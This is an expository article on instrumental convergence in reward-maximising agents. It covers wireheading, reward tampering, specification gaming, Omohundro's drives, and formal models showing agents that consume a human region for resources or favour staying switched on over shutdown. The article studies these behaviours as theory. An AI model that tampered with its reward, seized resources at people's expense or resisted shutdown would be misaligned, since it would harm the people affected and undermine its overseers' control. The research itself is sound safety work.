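# Resource acquisition as an instrumental goal of reward-maximising AI agents

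## Rewards, goals and resources

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Acquiring resources is the standard example in writing on artificial intelligence. A system that does not value electricity for its own sake may still try to secure a supply, because it can do nothing without power. Much the same is true of computing hardware, raw materials and money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims would share some instrumental goals.

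Much of the discussion concerns agents that maximise a reward, a number that scores how well they are doing. Suppose an agent knows which few bytes of a computer's memory hold that number, and it can get control of a planet's worth of hardware. It might write the largest number that fits in those bytes and leave the planet alone. It might build more memory so that a larger number fits, or use the hardware to guard the bytes it already has. Or it might ignore the bytes and use the hardware for the task the number was supposed to track. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists an extreme version of the memory-building case among the dangers of very capable machines. In that version, the agent tries to turn all the matter in the universe into memory for an ever larger number.

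The course an agent would take depends on exactly what it maximises, and people use "reward-maximising" to mean at least three different things.

### Agents, reward and return

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on their expected effects. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built around reward, divides the agent's activity into steps. At each step, the agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to a state or action. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step it spends inside, which favours a quick exit.

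The usual objective is the return, which adds up the rewards over time and shrinks the later ones. If r_t is the reward at step t, counting from zero, then

return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Say γ is 0.9 and an agent in a paperclip workshop can earn a reward of 1 on each of three steps. Its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Now give it another plan: earn nothing on the opening step, because setting up an extra machine takes up that step, and then earn 2 on each of the remaining steps. That comes to 0 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, so the extra machine is worth having. With γ at 0.5 the totals are 1.5 with the machine and 1.75 without it, and the agent does better to leave the machine alone. The crossover lies at a γ of about 0.62.

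Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue for ever. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Without discounting, the total would be infinite. If the reward is bounded, meaning it cannot exceed a fixed maximum, and γ is below 1, the return cannot exceed that maximum divided by (1 − γ).

An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it uses the expected return, which is the sum of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability. Decision theory generalises this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5 and is better than a certain 4. The scale of these numbers is partly a matter of convention,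 so they can be rescaled by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Textbooks place the calculation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. On a real machine, the designers have to ensure this. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, which a capable agent might be able to alter. They therefore distinguish the observed reward, the number the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, the number that would encourage the task its designers had in mind. The stored reward is the observed reward as physically recorded in memory.

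The record might hold either the reward for the current step or, as in Yampolskiy's universe of memory, a running total. An agent that sums per-step rewards gains from every further step on which the record is high, so how long the record survives matters to it. An agent that cares about a running total wants that total to be large, no matter when it gets there.

### Final and instrumental goals

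A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. A common teaching example in reinforcement learning is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Driving back to the charger earns 0, but the robot may still do it because a charged battery lets it find more cans and avoid the penalty. Charge is then an instrumental goal, even though it isn't specified in the reward function.

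According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's observed reward. This test concerns what would in fact increase reward, whether or not a particular system is clever enough to notice. For an agent with a utility function instead of a reward, the same test works with expected utility.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. A miser wants money for its own sake, while a shopkeeper wants it to buy goods. If the shopkeeper could get the goods without paying, the shopkeeper would no longer need money for them, but the miser would still want money.

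### Three meanings of "reward-maximising"

A hypothetical agent runs a machine that bends wire into paperclips. A sensor counts the clips as they fall from the chute, and each minute's count goes into memory as the agent's reward. The designers want paperclips. In ordinary operation, making clips raises the count, so an observer couldn't tell which kind of reward-maximiser the agent is. Then the agent discovers that it can write to the memory directly. In the next minute, it can either run the machine, making 100 clips and recording a count of 100, or write a count of 1,000,000 to memory and make no clips.

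Some people who call such a system reward-maximising mean that it values what the reward measures. The agent wants there to be paperclips, and the count is useful to it only as information about how many there are. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call this a utility agent and define the value of an action a as

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

summed over all states s, where P(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to reaching state s by taking action a, and u(s) is the utility of that state. Let u be the number of new clips. Running the machine is worth 100 and writing to memory is worth 0. The reward does not appear in the formula at all, so no entry in memory can make the second option look better. If the sensor broke, this agent would go on making clips uncounted, and might repair the sensor if it needed the information.

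Others mean a system that values the reward signal itself. Everitt and Hutter's definition for this case is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

summed over states s and rewards r. The agent predicts the state, then predicts what reward it will observe in that state, and the observed reward is what it counts. Running the machine is still worth 100, but writing to memory is now worth 1,000,000. Even if the attempt had only one chance in a thousand of working, and left the record at zero when it failed, it would be worth 1,000. The clips were an instrumental goal for this agent all along, and it drops them once it finds a shorter route. With a broken sensor it would have no reason to make another clip until the count worked again. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people facing the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its user the most pleasant delusions and makes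 them useless to the real world. The agent that values the signal would go in; the utility agent would stay out.

The remaining sense concerns the system's history. Engineers trained it with reward: each time reward arrived, the training procedure made the decisions leading up to it more likely in similar situations. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, stresses that this describes how the system came about and leaves open what goals it now has. Training on reward equally favours anything that always accompanied reward. If the goal in every training maze was also the only red object, training reinforced reaching red objects too. The paperclip agent might have learned a drive to make clips, a drive to see the count rise, a habit of keeping the wire feeding, or some mixture that has no short name. Its reward function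 alone is therefore not enough to predict what it will do if it finds the way into memory.

TurnTrout proposes defining a "reward optimizer" by its choices, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. People disagree about how often training produces these agents, as the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* shows.

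The three agents would also differ in what use they had for a planet's worth of hardware. The agent that values clips could use the planet as wire, and would need machines and power to bend it. To know what use the merely trained agent had for the planet, we would have to find out what its training had instilled. The agent that values the signal doesn't need clips, and this section opened by asking what it would need a planet for.

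### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising the reward signal directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, illustrates this with a counter inside an agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is with its situation. The agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up.

The idea comes from experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat in an open field, and noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. In later tests, the animal could turn on the current itself. Yampolskiy, who traces the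 term to these experiments, describes rats that pressed a lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost interest in food and water, and died early.

The word "wirehead" seems to have come from science fiction, but its first appearance is uncertain. Larry Niven's novella *The Organleggers* (1969), later retitled *Death by Ecstasy*, is often credited as the source. It is about a dead man whose skull implant had stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) calls him a "current" addict, and a contributor to the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* who browsed through the story found "current addiction" but not "wirehead". The same reader found "wirehead" in Niven's *The Defenseless Dead* (1973). Another contributor remembers it from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gives no page. This thin evidence supports little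 more than that Niven was using the word by 1973.

Wireheading can happen without a brain or a modern learning system. Yampolskiy counts counterfeiting as a human case, because money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and counterfeiters produce money without providing either. He also describes Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to discover useful rules and rate them by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so its own rating rose very high.

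The paperclip agent could inflate its count by holding a picture of falling clips in front of the sensor, rewriting the counting program, or writing to the record that stores the count. Everitt and colleagues call the first of these tampering with the reward function's input and the other two tampering with the reward function. They illustrate the latter with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, fix how much a rock and a diamond are worth, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on a particular square. An agent that succeeds in maximising observed reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

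Everitt and colleagues also discuss a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007, in which the agent uses its current reward function to score every future it imagines. It therefore gives no extra credit to a future in which that function has become more generous. Such an agent resembles the one that values clips, although its programmers still describe its goal as a reward.

A paperclip agent that shook the chute so that one clip passed the sensor twice would be finding an unintended way to score well, which is called specification gaming. Another example is a program that passes its tests because a person or model copied the expected answers into it. The scoring mechanism is intact, but the solution is bad. In a later essay, TurnTrout complains that the phrase "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and raising the reward number for its own sake. The two can be hard to tell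 apart from outside, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

### What counts as a resource

A resource is anything that expands what an agent can do. Computing power, energy and matter are physical resources. Money is also a resource when there are people or other agents to trade with.

An agent that lacks one resource can often use another to get it. Silicon and copper can be made into processors and memory, which run on electricity. Energy yields usable matter when a smelter uses electricity to extract aluminium from its ore. Matter yields energy when it is used as fuel or built into a solar panel. Computing power yields other resources less directly, by helping an agent design a better solar panel, work out where ore is likely to be, or produce work that somebody will pay for.

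None of these conversions is complete, and all of them use up other resources. A processor turns nearly all the electricity it draws into low-grade heat, little of which can be reused to run it. The elements in rock occur in proportions that suit some products better than others. Conversion also takes equipment and time. To turn a planet into computer memory, an agent would first need to build mines, factories and power stations, and the longer this took, the more the discount factor would reduce the value of the reward it expected at the end.

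## Why resources help with almost any goal

The paperclip agent that used a step to set up an extra machine gave up some clips at the start to make more later. An agent that wanted to win chess games or prove theorems could also gain by getting more equipment first, as long as the extra output outweighed the delay. The case for resource acquisition as a convergent instrumental goal is that agents with nearly any goal can benefit from such trade-offs, and that a capable agent would notice them.

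### Drives as defaults

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Designers don't have to build a drive into a system, because it follows from having any goal at all. They may be able to counteract it, for example by including concern for other people in the goal. A machine that leaves other people's property alone because its designers made it care about property is therefore not a counterexample to his claim.

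The argument begins with rationality. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro cites a theorem from economics that says an agent can rule out such losses only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility. Competitors push people and animals only part of the way towards this, because they exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all its weaknesses in advance, so he expects self-improving systems to come close to the rational agent of economics.

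In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) doubts that the pressure on agents to be consistent is so strong. A bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities bets that together guarantee it a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves itself some effort. This probably doesn't matter much for the argument about resources, because an agent with a few inconsistent preferences can still see that a second machine would make more paperclips.

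An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to acquire resources. More space, time, free energy and matter let it carry out plans that were previously out of its reach, and for almost any goal some of those plans will be better than the ones it already had. Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of his argument, explains that the robot needs processors to run its search and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Its utility function contains nothing about law or property, so breaking into computers and robbing banks count as ways to get these things, alongside paying for them. The robot also does better to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and whoever reaches them first can keep others out. It therefore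 has a reason to explore, eventually including space, where most resources are.

Omohundro treats using resources efficiently as a complement to acquiring them. The robot uses resources once to improve its search algorithm, and the improvement helps in every later game. It should also move resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any part. If another gigabyte of memory would improve its play more than another processor of the same price, it should give up some processors for memory. Even an efficient robot would still benefit from more resources, because its goal is to win as many games as possible.

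In the talk, Omohundro also mentions a chess robot whose utility is the number of wins recorded in an internal register. The robot could wirehead by increasing that number directly. His remedy is to define utility in terms of what should happen in the world. He doesn't discuss how much hardware such a robot might try to acquire to keep increasing the register.

### Surplus resources and falling costs

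Bostrom accepts the idea behind Omohundro's drives but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, people have no drive to file a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. In Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, a shared goal must be useful in a wide range of situations as well as for a wide range of final goals. He expects the pattern to be clearest in very intelligent agents, which are more likely to recognise what would help them.

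People accumulate far more than they need to live, but often for status, friends or influence. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to infer that a superintelligence without these social motives would stop at a modest level, such as the hardware to run its own mind and a pleasant virtual world. His first reason is that this underestimates what an agent with mature technology could do with a surplus. It could use more computing power to run its mind faster and for longer, or to run simulated people and whole civilisations. It could use more matter to build backup systems, in case something destroyed the original, and defences around whatever it valued. Projects like these could easily use up more than a planet.

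An agent could also gain far more resources than it uses to acquire them. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from material it finds. Once an agent can make one that works, it can spread through a large part of the universe by building and launching only that probe, assuming nobody is in the way. If every probe built two more, the 37th generation would number about 137 billion, comparable to the number of stars in the Milky Way. Bostrom describes a sphere of infrastructure growing outwards at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries everything else out of reach.

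When expanding takes so few resources, even small benefits justify it. Bostrom illustrates this with an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of using the resources at home, and to build stronger and stronger defences around the region. He thinks both could continue indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

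That conclusion depends heavily on costs continuing to fall. Suppose one planet's worth of defences cuts the chance of losing the home region from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, and each further planet's worth halves it again. If a planet costs the agent as much as a one-in-a-million chance of losing the region, it should take 16 planets and stop, because the 17th would reduce the danger by less than one in a million. If the cost of each planet halves along with the benefit, the agent never reaches a stopping point. (Discounting doesn't create one by itself, as Bostrom argues in a footnote, since it shrinks future costs along with future gains.)

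Bostrom also limits the claim, predicting "unlimited" acquisition only for a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition. If an agent can't easily acquire resources or turn raw matter into something useful, expansion may not be worth the effort. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Even the suspicion that powerful rivals exist raises strategic considerations that he says nobody fully understands.

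### Minsky's machine

The best-known illustration, which predates both papers, is a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a standard textbook for it. Minsky imagined a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. In the version on LessWrong's encyclopedia page *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine uses all the matter in the solar system. That page lists Minsky only as a possible origin of the idea.

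The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, without the search consuming the Earth's resources. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

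So this problem did not require a planet of supercomputers, but Minsky's machine could not have predicted that. If it assigned even a small probability to needing vastly more hardware, and could get the hardware without giving up anything it valued, getting it was the better choice. A proof would not necessarily have removed its reason to acquire more computers, either. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and then the parts that mattered through a second, independently written one. A machine seeking as much certainty as possible could keep adding checkers, much as an agent in another of Bostrom's footnotes keeps inspecting its 32 paperclips.

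In Minsky's example, the hardware might help and the machine doesn't care about what it destroys. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has exact counterparts to both points.

### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the mathematics is not difficult, and that anyone who already considers Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. The main benefit of formalising the argument is that each assumption has to appear in the definitions, where a sceptic can find it.

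The model's universe consists of n regions. At each step, region i is in some state s_i and the agent chooses an action a_i for it. The state and action together determine the region's next state. One region might be a workshop, and another a meadow with iron ore under it.

The agent also holds a set of resources, R. It can allocate parts of this set to different regions, though never the same item to two regions at once, and the allocation determines which actions it can take in each. To drill in the meadow, it has to send a drill there. Write Out_i(R_i, a_i, s_i) for the resources that come back from region i when the agent allocates R_i to it and takes action a_i. The agent's resources at the next step are

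(whatever it did not allocate) ∪ Out_1 ∪ Out_2 ∪ … ∪ Out_n

Resources in this sense include more than energy and matter. A manufacturing technique can be a resource if having it makes certain actions possible. The idea also covers space travel, because the agent's actions have no effect in distant regions until it has acquired and used what the journey requires.

The agent's utility has one term for each region,

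U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

and only the final state counts. Of all the strategies that its resources allow, the agent follows one with the highest U.

A *null action* in region i brings back nothing new, so Out_i(R_i, a_i, s_i) ⊆ R_i. Mowing the meadow is null, because only the mower comes back. Drilling for ore is non-null. The agent is *indifferent* to region i if U_i has the same value in every possible state of the region. Its only possible reason to act there is then to get something it can use elsewhere.

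A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that includes at least one non-null action and in which every action returns at least what it borrowed (Out_i ⊇ R_i). For example, the agent might send a drill into the meadow and get back the drill and a load of ore. This plan is *compatible* with the agent's plan for the other regions if the drill isn't needed there at the time. A *free lunch* borrows nothing, as when the agent picks up loose ore by hand, so it is compatible with every plan for the other regions.

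Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", their term for a sequence of actions that each return the resources they use. The panels take energy to make and later return it. Strictly, the example fits the definition only if making the panels and recovering the energy count as a single action, since making them uses energy without immediately returning it.

### Three theorems

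**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy b is compatible with a cheap lunch c in that region, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

If b already includes such an action, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, we can form a new strategy by replacing b's actions in region i with c and keeping the rest. The cheap lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, so everything outside region i happens as before. Region i may end up in a different state, but this doesn't affect the agent's utility. The new strategy has the same utility as b, so it is optimal too.

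This result is weak because it shows only that digging up the meadow is among the agent's best options, and leaving the meadow alone may be another. To conclude that the agent will dig, we also have to assume that the ore is useful to it.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without getting anything from region i. Suppose there is a plan b for the other regions with U(b) > u, and a cheap lunch c in region i that is compatible with b and supplies what b needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

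The supply condition requires region i to provide what plan b needs by the time plan b needs it. If P^t is what the cheap lunch borrows at step t, and R^(t+1) is what plan b needs from region i at the next step, then R^(t+1) ⊆ Out_i(P^t, c^t, s_i^t) − P^t. For example, if an agent borrows a drill to mine ore for a workshop, the ore must arrive before the workshop uses it, and the borrowed drill doesn't count towards the supply.

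For the proof, let d be the strategy that follows c in region i and b everywhere else. The conditions guarantee that the agent can carry it out. Let e be any strategy that takes only null actions in region i, and let u_i be the constant value that the agent places on that region. Then

U(d) = U(b) + u_i > u + u_i ≥ U(e)

The last step holds because e gets nothing new out of region i. The agent could therefore have achieved e's results in the other regions without region i, and u is the most it could achieve that way. Since d does better than every such e, every optimal strategy exploits region i.

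Theorem 3 extends Theorem 2 to an agent that cares a little about region i. Let Δ_i be the difference between the agent's utility for the best and the worst state of the region. If U(b) > u + Δ_i and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

At worst, d leaves the region in the state the agent likes least and e leaves it in the state the agent likes most. In that case e is better by Δ_i within the region, but d gains more than Δ_i elsewhere.

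A non-null action as small as taking a single shovelful of ore would satisfy all three theorems. To show how far an agent might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe in which they can count everything.

### The Bit Universe

Each region of the Bit Universe contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disorder. At every step, the agent can burn up to one bit in each region. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region, where w_i is the weight of region i.

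This example has two regions of three bits each. The factory region, f, starts as 0 0 0 and has weight 1. People live in the other region, h, which starts as 1 0 1. The agent starts with no energy.

Let w_h be 0, so that the agent is indifferent to the human region h. If it leaves h alone, it can burn one of the factory's three bits and use the energy to flip another. Burning the third bit would then leave nothing to flip, so the best utility it can reach without h is u = 1. If it burns all three bits in h, it gets three units of energy, flips every factory bit to 1, and reaches a utility of 3. Burning requires no energy, so the human region is a free lunch, and since 3 > 1, Theorem 2 applies. The only optimal outcome is X X X in h and 1 1 1 in f.

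Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this more generally. Suppose at least m bits outside h start as 0, and the agent gives positive weight to every region other than h. Then every optimal strategy burns either all the bits in h or all but one. The agent can leave one bit unburned if there is a surplus 0 elsewhere to burn instead.

Now let the factory start as 1 1 1, with w_h still at 0. The agent already has a utility of 3 and can't improve on it. It might burn the human region or leave it alone, since both give the same utility. Theorem 1 still holds, but Theorem 2 does not, because no plan has U(b) > u. An agent that values only its stored reward would be in the same position if the record were already at its maximum and nothing threatened it.

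Return to a factory of 0 0 0 and suppose the agent does care about the human region, so that w_h is positive. What it does depends on how much it cares:

| Weight w_h | Human region ends as | Factory ends with | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | X X X | three 1s | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 X 1 | two 1s, one X | 2 + 2w_h |
| Above 1 | 1 1 1 | one 1, two Xs | 1 + 3w_h |

At low weights, the agent still burns the human region for fuel. At middling weights, it keeps the two 1s there and burns only the 0, which contributed nothing. At weights above 1, it instead burns part of the factory to turn the last human bit into a 1. Here Δ_h is 3w_h, so Theorem 3's condition for interference is 3 > 1 + 3w_h, or w_h below 2/3. The agent still burns a human bit at weights between 2/3 and 1, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

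If the people in h like their region as it is, at 1 0 1, they don't get what they want, whatever weight the agent gives h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the general lesson that an agent will use a region for supplies if it doesn't care about it, and will rearrange the region to suit itself if it does. They consider it unlikely that the result would also suit people, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's are independent of them. But an agent with a high weight on h would give the residents what they want if they happened to want 1s. Any harm at a high weight therefore comes from the mismatch between what the agent and the residents value in h, which is a different problem from the agent's drive to acquire energy.

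The toy universe also makes extraction very easy. If burning a bit took more energy than it released, an indifferent agent would have no use for the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same test to real cases, including the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. They reply that an agent that can mine the asteroids would still gain by using the Earth as well, unless the Earth took more resources to exploit than it yielded. They think that implausible, since each square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day (roughly 3 kilowatt-hours) and holds some 10^8 joules in living matter. These are gross figures, however, and the theorem depends on what is left after collection and on whether the agent has anything better to do with it.

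### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume that utility is a sum over regions. Without that, "indifferent to region i" would have no clear meaning, and the proof of Theorem 2 could not add u_i to both sides. The proofs also assume that regions affect one another only through the resources they supply. If drilling in the meadow flooded the workshop, the agent could not change its plan for the meadow and assume that everything else stayed the same. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries between regions.

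In the model, extra resources never leave an agent worse off, because it keeps every option it had before and can leave the extra items unallocated. The model doesn't account for storage, maintenance or guarding. It also sets no limit on the number of steps and counts only the final state, so a detour to gather resources carries no penalty, even if it lasts a thousand years. For an agent that maximises a discounted return, by contrast, each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards.

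The agent is also a perfect maximiser: it finds the best of all feasible strategies, so it must know exactly how every region will respond to every action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could do this, and that their model may have little bearing on which strategies a bounded algorithm would find. They still think the model is informative about what a powerful approximate maximiser would do if it could work out how. The model can't be used to predict when a particular bounded agent would start to behave this way.

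A perfect maximiser finds the best strategy without effort, so it doesn't need a computer to think with. It would acquire processors only if they made new actions possible, as a drill does. The model therefore fits ore and energy better than it fits the hardware that Minsky's machine sought because it didn't know how to prove the theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this gap and suggest that a version for bounded agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power that theirs leaves out.

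The model also idealises the agent as standing outside its universe. No region contains the agent's processors or memory, so its actions cannot damage or enlarge them unless the modeller adds a special rule. One such rule would represent death by removing all the agent's useful actions if certain regions entered certain states. Another would represent faster hardware by letting the agent act more often once it had acquired certain resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call these solutions "somewhat ad hoc". The limitation matters for an agent that might alter its own stored reward, because the record of that reward is part of the world.

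The model also leaves out strategic competition between agents. It allows other agents inside a region only if the main agent can predict how they will respond, so it doesn't cover two equally capable agents that want the same resources and plan around each other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do conclude that their agent would trade with people for as long as trade got it more than force would.

Within these limits, the theorems show that an agent exploits a region it doesn't care about when the region yields resources the agent can use to do better than it otherwise could. They don't show how many goals such resources would help with. Other researchers have approached that question by proving theorems about goals chosen at random.

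## Whether most possible goals favour gaining power

Suppose engineers switch on a capable agent without knowing its goal, which might be to win chess games, write out the digits of π, or sit in one particular corner of a room. They could still try to predict its behaviour by treating its goal as a random draw from all the goals it might have. If nine in ten of those goals would lead an agent to start by getting a second computer, they could reasonably guess that this agent will do so too.

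*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims about power. Usefulness is the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably try to get power. Catastrophic pursuit is the claim that they would probably seek so much power that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

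Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many things, but that this doesn't make him likely to rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow argues similarly in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would be useful to almost anyone, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because it would take too much of their time and they would probably fail. Even usefulness needs to be defined more precisely. According to *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal.

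In this literature, power usually means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Computing capacity, energy and money count as power only to the extent that they provide that ability.

### A room and an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe the states an agent can be in and the moves between them, without specifying the rewards. They then ask which moves would be best under most possible reward functions.

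A simplified version of their example shows the method. An agent in a hallway must either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with a desk and a window, and it cannot reverse its choice. If it enters the room, it starts at the desk, and at every later step it can stay where it is or move to the other spot. It can therefore settle in any of three states: off, desk or window. The hallway also has a reward, but the agent collects it whichever option it chooses.

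Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average value that an agent could achieve from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average runs over reward functions R, and V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent could get from s if R were its reward function. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the discounted total into a kind of reward per step, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

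Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the same reward r at every later step. Those rewards add up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. Since r averages 1/2, being off has a power of 1/2. At the desk, the agent can settle on whichever of the two spots has the higher reward. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so the desk has a power of 2/3. A third spot within one step's reach would raise this to 3/4.

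The switched-off agent has a power of 1/2 only because a random reward for being off is sometimes high. The figures also depend on how we draw the rewards. If we knew that the agent was rewarded only for being off, the off state would have more power than the desk.

### Shuffling the rewards

To get a result that doesn't depend on the draw, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and deal it out to the states in every possible order. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three states, there are six deals:

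| Off | Desk | Window | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room if γ is above 1/2, switch off if it is below |

The room is the better choice in four of the six deals when γ is above 1/2, but in only three when γ is below 1/2. The deal that changes has a reward of 1 at the desk and 3 at the window. With γ below 1/2, the agent is too impatient to take a step at the desk for 1 before reaching the 3.

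At least as many assignments of rewards favour the room as favour switching off. If an assignment makes switching off strictly better, swapping the rewards of the off state and the desk produces one that favours the room, because the agent can now get the higher reward by staying at the desk. Each assignment that favours switching off has its own partner that favours the room, so those that favour switching off can never be in the majority.

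The general theorem covers any two actions, a and b, that lead to separate parts of the map, neither of which the agent can reach by another route. It also requires that, after some relabelling of states, the agent could do everything after a that it could do after b. Under these conditions, for any reward function and discount factor, at least as many permutations of the reward function favour a over b as favour b over a. By the same kind of count, a tends to lead to at least as much power as b.

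For a very patient agent, the share of reward functions that favour staying on can be very large. As γ approaches 1, the agent's average reward depends almost entirely on where it settles rather than on what it passes through. If the room had 99 spots, switching off would be best in only one deal in a hundred, assuming no two rewards were equal. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops at a single final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other places and loops. Staying alive is therefore better in the long run under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

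The theorem supports the claim that power is useful for most goals. It also supports the claim that an agent will pursue power, but only if the agent acts optimally, faces the kind of choice the theorem describes, and is equally likely to have any of the permuted reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the permutations aren't equally likely in practice. Resources don't appear in the theorem. They only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

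An action that leads to more power can be the worse choice under most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues explain that power depends on a mean, while the chance of being optimal behaves more like a median. An option that yields very high reward under a minority of reward functions can have the higher mean and still be worse under most of them.

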